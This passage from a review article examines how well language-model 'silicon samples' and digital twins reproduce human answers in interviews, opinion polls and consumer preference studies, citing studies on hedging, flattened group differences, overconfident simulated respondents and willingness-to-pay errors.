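These workers were using chatbots to answer for themselves, probably without supplying a profile, so their answers were not simulated responses in the usual sense. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI. Their percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 respondents came from Prolific, so some of the differences may come from the two groups of workers rather than from AI use. The results are best read as a warning about what models write when the prompt doesn't specify whom to imitate or how much to say.

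Interviews give researchers more chances to notice a simulated participant's limits. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat an interview from one of their own recent studies, with a model playing the participant. The researchers kept the real transcript open for comparison. At first they were surprised by how similar the model's stories were to their participants'. After several more questions, they began to notice differences and found that the model's answers lacked context and the feel of lived experience.

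The researchers also raised objections that a better model might not resolve. They could not tell whose standpoint the answers expressed, and their own assumptions carried more weight because they had written the description of the participant. The people represented could not consent or refuse. Some feared that simulation would erase communities' own accounts and weaken the standing of qualitative research.

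The researchers knew they were talking to a model, so their reactions cannot show whether they would have spotted it unaided. But the change in their opinion matters for anyone impressed by a five-minute trial of a simulated participant. The prompt asked for detailed answers and personal anecdotes, which may also have kept the model from shrugging off questions, changing the subject or declining to answer, as real participants sometimes do.

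### Whose doubt does a hedge express?

Models sometimes hedge without being told to. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT hedged in 7.5% of its responses, although 67% of its answers were wrong.

In a simulation, a hedge could reflect the model's own uncertainty or that of the person it is playing, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a model plays a woman who has never heard of the Stanley Cup. The model can name the sport, but she can't, so a faithful simulation should hesitate. Asked how many hours she worked last week, she may be quite sure, while the model has to make up a number unless her profile contains it.

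Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied the model's own uncertainty. When a model wrote a sentence with a hedge, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, the model's confidence in that sentence was 0.75. They then averaged the confidence of every sentence that contained "I think" to get a value for "I think" on that set of questions. This method allows a model to use words in its own way, so "perhaps" could mean high confidence if the model used it that way consistently.

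Even by this generous standard, the 13 models did poorly. Different hedges had similar confidence values, and each hedge's value shifted between question sets. Most models ranked the hedges in a fairly stable order, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges at all may therefore indicate its confidence much better than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably".

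The role a model plays also affects how it hedges. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in several settings, casting the model as, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Most models expressed uncertainty much more often in strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, than in a neutral setting. How well their hedges matched their mistakes also varied widely between settings.

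People also hedge more when speaking to their superiors, so part of this shift may be realistic. But nobody compared the models with people in the same roles, and an employer who reads a simulated employee's "I believe so" cannot tell whether it reflects doubt, deference or the model's usual phrasing.

Better prompting and training can make models hedge more reliably when they are wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's correct answers sounded more confident than its wrong ones; chance would give 50%. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini scored 57% by default and 67% when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure. Training a smaller model on examples of well-judged hedging also helped.

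That helps people who ask a chatbot for facts, but it could make simulated respondents less realistic. Suppose a profile describes a committed conservative, and the model answers "oppose" in 19 out of 20 attempts. A model trained to express its own confidence would give that answer firmly, but the person behind the profile might be torn and answer differently next month. Suchecki and Florès found that simulated answers follow profiles far more closely than people's answers do, so such training would tend to make simulated respondents sound too sure.

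### Why models leave markers out

One common explanation is that models learn mostly from written text, from which people have removed their hesitations and restarts. Mayor and colleagues suggest this, as does *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models* (2025). Some evidence on hedges supports it. Ulmer and colleagues found that the hedges most common in several large text collections also tended to be common in models' answers, although they could not confirm that the models had trained on those collections.

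The evidence is weaker for spoken behaviour. A team at Tufts University found that a model was much worse than people at spotting moments when a listener could start to speak. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in on a conversation* (2024) attributes this to the lack of transcribed speech in training data, but Mayor and colleagues cite research in which models still failed at this task after extra training on conversation. The models in the Dialpad audit produced plenty of fillers on request, so they had clearly learned that people say "um". Training on written text therefore cannot be the whole reason they leave fillers out, though it might explain why they put them in odd places.

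Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers reward the kind of answers that people prefer. The evidence for this cause is better, at least for hedges. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments on reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during this stage. These gave lower scores to hedged statements than to plain ones, and language models that had not gone through this stage were less biased towards confident wording. Bian and colleagues found that the higher-rated answers in two datasets widely used for this stage were more positive in tone. This fits the agreeable behaviour of simulated groups, but it is only a correlation.

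The same explanation for fillers is still a guess. *Prompts versus Rules* proposes it but does not test it, because the developers of the three models do not publish their training details. A direct test would give the same phone-call prompt to a model before and after this stage of training and count the fillers and self-repairs.

A third explanation is that a model doesn't have to start speaking before its reply is complete, as a person might when a listener is waiting. Dialpad's simulator sends complete replies to its speech program, so the speech is never interrupted by unfinished planning. The simulator still pauses before replying, because it waits for half a second of silence and then for its models to run. In real phone calls, slow replies are more likely than fast ones to be refusals, so a willing simulated customer may sound reluctant only because the software is slow.

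None of these studies tested the effect of time pressure. Developers could test it by making a model start speaking before it has finished composing its reply, then checking whether it hesitates before difficult words. Even if it did, the "um" would come where the model had trouble, which might be a part that the person it was playing would have found easy.

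## Opinion surveys repeated with simulated respondents

Most opinion polls record only the option a respondent chooses, so they contain few markers for a simulation to lose, and researchers can judge a simulated poll by its answers alone. They ask people and simulated respondents with matching profiles the same questions, then compare the averages, the spread of answers and the relations between answers. If each simulated respondent is the digital twin of a known person, researchers can also compare each twin's answers with that person's. Simulations tend to match the averages better than any of the other measures.

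### Where simulated answers come close

Argyle and colleagues' simulated voters are the best-known early success. For the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the tetrachoric correlation between real and simulated votes was at least 0.90. This measure estimates how closely the leanings behind two yes-or-no choices agree. In an evenly divided electorate, a value of 0.90 means that the real and simulated votes match in about 86% of cases. That is impressive for a model from 2020, but the backstories included each person's party and ideology, and knowing that someone is a strong Republican is usually enough to guess their vote.

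Richer profiles seemed to work on a wider range of questions. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built digital twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, with a relative accuracy of 85%.

Relative accuracy allows for the fact that people do not always repeat their own answers. If a respondent gives the same answer again 80% of the time, and her twin matches her 68% of the time, the twin's relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%. This figure is easy to misread as the share of answers the twin got right, which is 68%. It also needs a simple baseline for comparison. If the most popular answer to each question matches hers 60% of the time, a model that knows nothing about her could score 75% by always giving that answer.

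Peng and colleagues are also concerned that the study's data are not public and that nobody outside the project can tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. A twin based on an interview in which the participant discussed abortion for ten minutes should do well on a question about abortion.

Models have also predicted the results of experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones. The model was therefore good at telling which treatments would have larger effects, but the predicted sizes could still be wrong, because predictions of 3, 6 and 9 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that models do overestimate the effects of experiments.

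Models simulate respondents more accurately on some topics than on others. On a Chilean opinion survey, they answered questions about trust with more than 90% accuracy. It would help to know how divided the public was on each question, since a model can reach 90% by always choosing an answer that nine in ten people give.

Models may also do better on familiar questions, because they could have seen the questions and published results in training. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, although the size of the drop varied between models. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar pattern. Its twins came close to the public's approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure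 constantly, but were up to 12.8 percentage points off on questions that pollsters ask less often. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a survey with a simulation. Researchers mostly run new surveys to ask questions that nobody has answered yet, and a simulation's success on old questions is least reliable as a guide to how well it will do on these.

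### Too much agreement

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, prompted ChatGPT to answer as American survey respondents with given profiles and rate their warmth towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those from human respondents, but individual ratings varied less. The relations between ratings and respondents' characteristics often differed from those in the human data. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

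Simulated respondents' answers can vary far less than people's. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a comparison by Dalloul and Pfeifer of five models with three surveys of expected inflation. The models came within a percentage point of the average human forecast. But 44–70% of respondents in the human surveys gave a figure more than three points away from the most common one, and almost no simulated respondents did.

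This might satisfy a central bank that wanted only the average, but one that wanted to know how many households expect prices to rise by 8% would find practically none in the simulation. These five models are no longer recent, but newer ones have the same problem.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American pollster, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality surveys. Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

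Nearly unanimous simulated answers could mislead a client more than a moderate error in the average. Suppose 70% of people support a proposal and a simulation puts support at 97%. The simulation correctly shows a majority but misses an opposition large enough to organise a campaign. A focus group drawn from the simulated public would rarely include anyone who opposes the proposal.

### Exaggerated and erased group differences

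Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, whereas Verasight's understated them. On some questions, Verasight's Democratic and Republican twins were closer together than real Democrats and Republicans, with answers nearer to an even split. Both results can hold if the direction of the error depends on the question, as Ratto (2026) found in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*.

Ratto compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different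 ways on the same question, so a researcher could not apply one correction to all of them.

Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. It may seem strange that a model could do worse than ignoring groups altogether, but a small example shows how:

| | Real support | Survey average | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
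| Group A | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Group B | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| Average error | – | 5 points | 10 points |

The model correctly predicts that group B is more supportive and that overall support is 55%. It does worse than the average because it predicts a gap of 30 points when the real gap is 10. When a model has the overall level right, it beats the average only if its predicted gap is in the right direction and less than double the real one. Real differences between demographic groups are often small, so a model can fairly easily exceed that limit.

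Ratto's comparison shows that the models' adjustments for each group made the estimates worse on balance. A company that already has an overall figure from a real poll should therefore not use these models to break it down by education or income. The comparison doesn't prove that a simulation is useless when there are no human data, because then there is no survey average to use instead.

The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, they erased differences between groups in access to services and other aspects of people's lives. A health department that used simulated residents to find out who has trouble seeing a doctor could wrongly conclude that everyone has about the same difficulty, and base its spending on that conclusion.

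In an earlier test, Verasight ran an ordinary political poll of 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and had several models answer as each respondent, based on that person's demographic and political details. According to FlowingData, the models missed the overall figures for Trump's approval and voting intention by 4 to 23 points. The average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points among Black respondents.

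Models can also flatten a group, giving answers that vary too little among its members. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, compared four models with 3,200 people and found this flattening. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers also often resembled what outsiders imagined members would say more than what members said themselves.

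Exaggerated differences between groups can hide this flattening from a researcher who checks only total variation. In Suchecki and Florès's European study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had 88% as much total variation as people's, but 70% of Gemini's variation came from differences between profiles, compared with 19% of people's. The simulated answers differed far too much between people with different backgrounds and far too little among people with the same background.

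In a May 2026 Pew Research Center *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy said that AI estimates stereotype groups, are less accurate for Republicans and understate disagreement. These errors make politics look simpler than it is, as if a campaign could predict what voters think from the groups they belong to and had little reason to ask them.

### Digital twins and their originals

Simulating groups is hard for a model that has only a few demographic facts, but digital twins have much more information. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They recruited 1,784 of these people for 19 further studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on topics including politics, privacy, creativity, fairness, luxury goods and jobs. Many of the studies were new, so the models could not have seen their results in training.

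Each person and their twin answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues then repeated the simulation with less information about each person:

| Information in the profile | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

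A model given the full profile beat random answers by 0.119, but a model given no information about the person beat them by 0.105. Demographic facts, which here included party and ideology, accounted for nearly all of the remaining 0.014. The difference in accuracy between giving the model 14 facts and giving it 500 answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

Correlation is a more informative measure of a twin because it shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. The full profile did improve the correlation, but the 0.197 it reached means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation with the one between height and intelligence. The empty profile still reached 0.080, perhaps because people and twins in the same experimental condition had seen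 the same material, so not all of the 0.197 reflects knowledge of the individual.

Park's team reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them differently. For each person, they compared the person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Suppose almost everybody strongly agrees that hospitals should be clean and strongly disagrees that children should pay income tax. A model that gives these typical answers for everyone will have a high correlation by this method, because its answers vary from question to question much as each person's do. It will have none by Peng and colleagues' method, which compares people on one question at a time. A company that wants to know which customers will leave needs the comparison between people.

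The averages were not reliable either. The twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give a similarly accurate average. This comparison is useful for judging what a simulation is worth, since ten interviews cost little and would also provide people's hesitations and reasons.

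Peng and colleagues name five distortions. The twins differed too little from each other (insufficient individuation) and relied on what is typical of a person's demographic group (stereotyping). They also represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases, and answered more rationally than people do. The last distortion is a problem for researchers studying confusion or doubt. For example, someone designing a pension form needs to know where people will make mistakes, and a twin that reasons too well won't make them.

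Peng and colleagues asked some experts to predict how the twins would behave, and the experts generally failed. A researcher's sense that a topic is suitable for simulation therefore cannot replace a test.

### Combinations of answers that nobody gave

A poll may not need each simulated respondent to match a particular person, as long as the silicon sample contains the same mixture of people as the public. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested this weaker requirement in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* by comparing whole sets of answers.

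Suppose half the public answers yes to all 20 questions in a survey and the other half answers no to all of them. A simulation that picks every answer by coin toss will also get 50% yes on each question, but it will consist almost entirely of moderates, who don't exist in the real public. Even the most similar of 100 simulated respondents will typically disagree with any given real person on four or five of the 20 questions.

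Kumagae and Kaneko's measure, the respondent coverage gap, works as follows:

1. Represent each respondent, real or simulated, by their answers to 100 questions.
2. For every real respondent, find the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and record the distance between them.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far the hardest people to match are from any simulated respondent.
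4. Repeat the calculation among the real respondents, comparing each with the most similar other person.
5. Divide the first result by the second.

The gap is *d*₉₅(real → simulated) / *d*₉₅(real → real). A value of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as another sample of people would. Higher values mean some people are further from any simulated counterpart.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on American respondents from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The models received up to eight demographic or political facts about the simulated person and a few of that person's earlier answers. For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko used three statistical generators. The first draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. The second, a latent class model, divides people into two types and draws each type's answers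 from separate distributions. The third, a copula, reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions as well as the distribution of answers to each question.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's distribution corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
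| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, in which each answer is drawn separately from the others. After correction for errors on single questions, the models did slightly better than the draws. They had therefore captured some of the relationships between opinions, but the errors had outweighed this advantage. None of them matched the latent class model or the copula.

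Llama-3.3-70B's simulated respondents stayed close to typical people, and unusual people had no simulated counterpart. On the Election Studies, Qwen3.5-9B also produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real person. A product team would overlook real customers because of the first failure and design for imaginary ones because of the second.

The statistical generators had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the generators were meant to match. They are a benchmark for what is possible with human data, and a researcher without such data could not build them. The main test also used small or inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Stronger models, more reasoning or a full record of earlier answers brought some results close to or past those of the independent draws, but no setting beat the copula.

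### "Don't know" and certainty

Simulated respondents seem to answer "don't know" less often than people do. In the 2025 test that FlowingData describes, about 3% of people gave that answer to Verasight's questions, and even the best model almost never did. Losing that 3% hardly affects an approval rating, but these questions were about a president everybody had heard of. The same tendency would distort the results more in a survey about an obscure regulation on which half the public has no view.

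If a developer made a random 3% of simulated respondents say "don't know", the overall rate would look right, but the answers would not help a researcher find out who the undecided people are.

Surveys can also ask people directly how sure they are, or test what they know. Pew's study treats certainty and factual knowledge separately from opinions. This separation matters because, on a question of fact, the model may answer from its own knowledge instead of the simulated person's, as when most of Aher and colleagues' simulated participants gave the correct melting point of aluminium. Researchers who used simulated respondents to test whether the public understands a new tax could easily conclude, wrongly, that the explanatory leaflet had worked.

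Certainty is harder to check because there is no answer key. Whether a group agrees or splits evenly does not show how sure its members are, though agreement among simulated respondents is sometimes taken for certainty. When 97% of a silicon sample gives the same answer, the figure reflects how strongly the model associates that answer with the profiles. It does not measure how firmly the people those profiles describe would hold it.

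A researcher could check simulated certainty in the same way as simulated markers, by testing whether people later change their answers more often on questions where their twins rated the answer as unsure. The researcher could then use people's own certainty ratings to see how much of this change was predictable.

### How good are the human answers?

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that critics hold it to a standard that other methods do not meet, since ordinary statistical models also produce too little variation. If a regression predicts each person's answer from their profile, and the profile explains 19% of the variance in answers, the standard deviation of the predictions will be about 44% (√0.19) of the standard deviation of the human answers. Its predictions for people with the same profile will be identical.

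A researcher who fits a regression to human answers can measure the variation it leaves out and add random noise to match. This restores the spread of answers but doesn't improve predictions for individuals. A researcher who replaces the survey with a language model, however, doesn't know how much variation is missing or for which groups. Corrections that use a small human sample can supply some of this information.

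People answer inconsistently, so a digital twin shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers with 100% accuracy. In the first test of the twins that Peng and colleagues later used, the twins had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of only about 82% (72% divided by 88%).

People's inconsistency can't explain the weak correlations in the later studies, though. Ahn and colleagues found that about 61% of the variation in people's personal deviations was stable over four weeks. If the same were true of Peng and colleagues' questions, a perfect simulated twin would correlate at about 0.78 (√0.61) with a person's answer on one occasion, compared with the 0.197 that the study's twins reached.

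A more serious problem for the critics is that some respondents in human surveys are fake. Opt-in polls, which let people volunteer online, attract bots and people who click through for the money. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) warns that fake respondents are becoming more sophisticated and harder to remove, and that they particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of screening them out. One, checking respondents against voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people.

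Some of these fake answers come from language models. When Pew Research Center coders classified written answers from such polls, they needed a category for "probable AI" alongside one for gibberish. Comparing simulated respondents with a contaminated panel could make the simulation look better than it is, because part of the "human" sample would be simulated too. It could also make a good simulation look bad if many panelists clicked at random. Researchers should compare simulations with surveys that recruit people at random, even though these cost more.

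Differences between human panels can also make a test of simulated respondents too easy to pass. CMOtech UK describes a study that put the same questions to several panels and to a simulated audience from a company called Electric Twin. The panels used the same quotas and weights, but their figures for voting intention differed by up to 20 points. On most questions, the simulated audience fell within the range of the human results. The disagreement between panels is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a single cheap panel, but the study is weak evidence for the simulation because a wide range of human results is easier to fall within.

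Election results provide a standard that doesn't depend on any survey panel. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the gap between the two main parties in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the simulated data and 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Fourteen races are too few to establish how big the difference usually is, and Verasight again has an interest in the outcome of the comparison.

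Elections are also an imperfect test of opinion, because the result depends on who turns out. Dimock points out that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to tell pollsters what they aspire to do. A simulation could match every answer in a poll and still get the election wrong, because it would reproduce respondents' mistaken predictions about whether they would vote.

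## Preference studies: ratings, purchases and feedback on AI answers

Market researchers often ask about products that do not exist yet, and a shopper who hears about cucumber-flavored toothpaste has probably never considered the idea. Opinion questions can also catch people unprepared, as Zaller and Feldman argued, but many voters have backed the same party for years. In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that changing how a question is asked can reverse people's preferences. Many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them in response to the question instead of recalling them from memory.

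An "um" before such an answer may therefore show that the person has no settled preference yet. That would be useful for a company to know, because someone who says "um, maybe" to cucumber toothpaste could buy either one when it is on a shelf next to mint.

People can also contradict themselves within minutes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models at once, then ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Participants' general wishes were much steadier. When they saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. A profile that records these general wishes cannot include what someone will think of a conversation they have not had yet.

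### From a free reaction to a rating

Companies often ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Language models tend to answer 3. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, avoided asking for a number:

1. They gave the model a consumer's age, income and other known characteristics, along with a slide presenting a product idea.
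2. They asked how likely the consumer was to purchase it, and the model wrote a brief reply, such as "I'd probably buy it".
3. A second model converted the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It did the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. A program measured how similar the reply was to each statement, subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.
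5. It repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

For example, similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60 become 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10 after the subtraction. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33% for the ratings 1 to 5, and an average rating of 4.0.

This method takes some account of hedges, since "probably" can shift a reply from 5 towards 4. But the spread of probabilities depends on how close the reference statements are to each other in the embedding. Even a very firm reply would produce some spread, so the spread doesn't measure the consumer's doubt.

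Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys of ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses in all:

| Model and method | Similarity to the human distribution (maximum 1) | Share of the attainable correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, free reply | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, free reply | 0.80 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, free reply, no demographic facts | 0.91 | 50% at best |

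The last row shows why the spread of answers is not enough to judge a silicon sample. When Gemini was given no demographic facts, its ratings had the most humanlike spread of all, but they were much worse at showing which products people liked more.

To calculate the 90% figure, Maier and colleagues randomly divided each survey's respondents into halves and correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. They then divided the correlation between people and simulation by this human correlation. If the two halves correlated at 0.80, for instance, the correlation between people and simulation would be 0.72. The figure is often described as a share of human test–retest reliability, but nobody took a survey twice. It also does not show that any simulated consumer agreed with the person behind the profile.

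It doesn't measure purchases either, because the respondents rated product ideas without having to spend any money. Even so, hugobowne, in *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, describes the simulated respondents as matching "real human purchasing behaviour".

Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal-care products, and the others work for PyMC Labs, which helped develop the method. Both firms could benefit from a cheap replacement for consumer panels. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on other surveys. They recommend using it to screen early ideas and saving human panels for the most promising ones.

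### What people would pay

Asking people directly what they would pay for a feature works poorly, so market researchers often use conjoint analysis. Respondents choose between products that differ in price and features, and a statistical model estimates how much each difference affects their choices. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of a one-dollar change in price gives the willingness to pay for that feature.

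Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, asked OpenAI's models to make product choices. In a pilot study with an early model, fluoride made a toothpaste more attractive by 1.647 units, and each extra dollar made it less attractive by 0.484. The model's willingness to pay for fluoride was therefore 1.647 / 0.484 ≈ $3.40, close to the $3.27 an earlier study found among people. For a deodorant without aluminium, the model's figure was $0.91, less than half the human figure of $1.97.

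The earlier fluoride result did not hold in the main study, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a willingness to pay $8.20 for fluoride, compared with $2.60 for people. Its values for a laptop's storage and memory were 64–90% of the human figures, but its value for a larger screen, which people wanted, was negative. Its answers also favoured pancake-flavoured toothpaste, whereas people would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept it instead of mint.

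A mistake of that kind is worse than an inaccurate price, because a company could launch a product that customers would pay to avoid. Companies also have the least data of their own on new features, which makes such a mistake harder to catch. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses put the value of a built-in laptop projector at $1,074, over three times the human figure. Responses from the newer GPT-4o put it at about $333, close to the human figure.

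The simulated customers also exaggerated the effect of income. Real people earning under $50,000 would pay $17.80 for each extra gigabyte of memory, and those earning over $150,000 would pay $19.40. The model's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60. It seems to have overgeneralized the idea that rich people buy expensive computers and poor people don't.

Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, corrected some of these errors. After training on people's choices among ordinary toothpastes, the model's answers correctly showed a dislike of both pancake and cucumber flavors, although the training data included no reactions to either. Training on laptop choices brought the model's estimate of a projector's value close to the human figure but made most of its estimates for tablets worse. Fine-tuning did not help the model reproduce differences between customer groups.

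In the October 2025 summary of this research, Brand and colleagues called the model's estimates "realistic and comparable" to human ones. By April 2026 they had revised the summary to call the estimates "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and to recommend language models as a supplement to human studies.

### Would they really buy it?

Simulated customers seem too willing to buy. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with an unpublished 2010 Korean survey that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The survey asked people whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take. Most models predicted the promotions' effect on brand choice well. But in four models, the simulated customers agreed to buy every time, while about 5% of people said no,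 so those models left out every uninterested customer even though the error barely affected the total.

The models did worst on the number of packs. The closest model was more than twice as far from the human answers as a simple forecast that used the same overall human distribution for every promotion. Asking the models to reason before answering made the match worse.

These were still survey answers, whereas *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real payments. A Chinese matchmaking service has an AI sales agent that talks to parents looking for a spouse for their adult child. Chen took conversations with parents who later paid and parents who did not, stopped each conversation at several points, and had a model write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

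Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance and 21.9% showed the parent considering the purchase, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of simulated messages. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost. The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real parents and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated parents would teach it to push too hard for a sale.

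Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This almost removed the average error, but simulated parents were now slightly too keen compared with real parents who never paid (by 0.10 of a step) and too reluctant compared with those who did (by 0.19). Chen concludes that the model had learned to show disinterest, but not which parents should show it.

Part of that remaining gap may be unavoidable. At the same point in a conversation, half of parents might reply "Busy" and never pay, while the other half ask the price and later pay. If nothing earlier distinguishes the two groups, the best possible simulator will generate "Busy" half the time. Its replies will seem too keen compared with those of non-buyers and too reluctant compared with those of buyers, which is the pattern Chen found. The result after sales pitches is better evidence of a real bias because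 it does not depend on sorting people by what they did later.

Other comparisons with real behaviour are mixed:

- *Synthetic Personalities* describes a study that checked GPT-4's map of similar car brands against human surveys and records of which cars people had traded in. The agreement was over 75%, but knowing that two brands are rivals is easier than knowing who will buy one. *Synthetic Personalities* also cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the group of customers became narrower.
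- *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) used 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Models that relied on a prompt alone predicted 11.86% of shoppers' actions correctly, and a small model trained on such sessions predicted 17.26%. Browsing is partly haphazard, so even a close friend of the shopper might not score very highly.
- Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You* reports on a test against two years of grocery purchases by American households. Too much information in the prompt made the models play up the character they had been given at the expense of evidence about what the person bought.

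### What a choice leaves out

Even a record of real purchases doesn't show how close people came to choosing something else. The time they took to decide can help show this. In the standard account, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger, so the person decides sooner.

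Let *v* be the strength of the preference and *a* the threshold, meaning how much evidence the person needs before choosing. If the person starts out neutral and the noise has a standard size, then

chance of choosing the favoured option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

average time to decide = (*a* / *v*) tanh(*av*).

With *a* = 1, a weak and a strong preference compare as follows:

| | Weak preference (*v* = 0.2) | Strong preference (*v* = 2) |
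| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the favoured option | 60% | 98% |
| Average time | 0.99 units | 0.48 units |
| Takes longer than 1 unit | 36% | 7% |

Suppose these two kinds of customer are equally common and both prefer mint toothpaste to cinnamon. If one of them picks mint, the chance that her preference is strong is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.60), or 62%, so we learn little from her choice about how strong her preference is. If she also took longer than one unit of time to choose, the chance falls to 24%.

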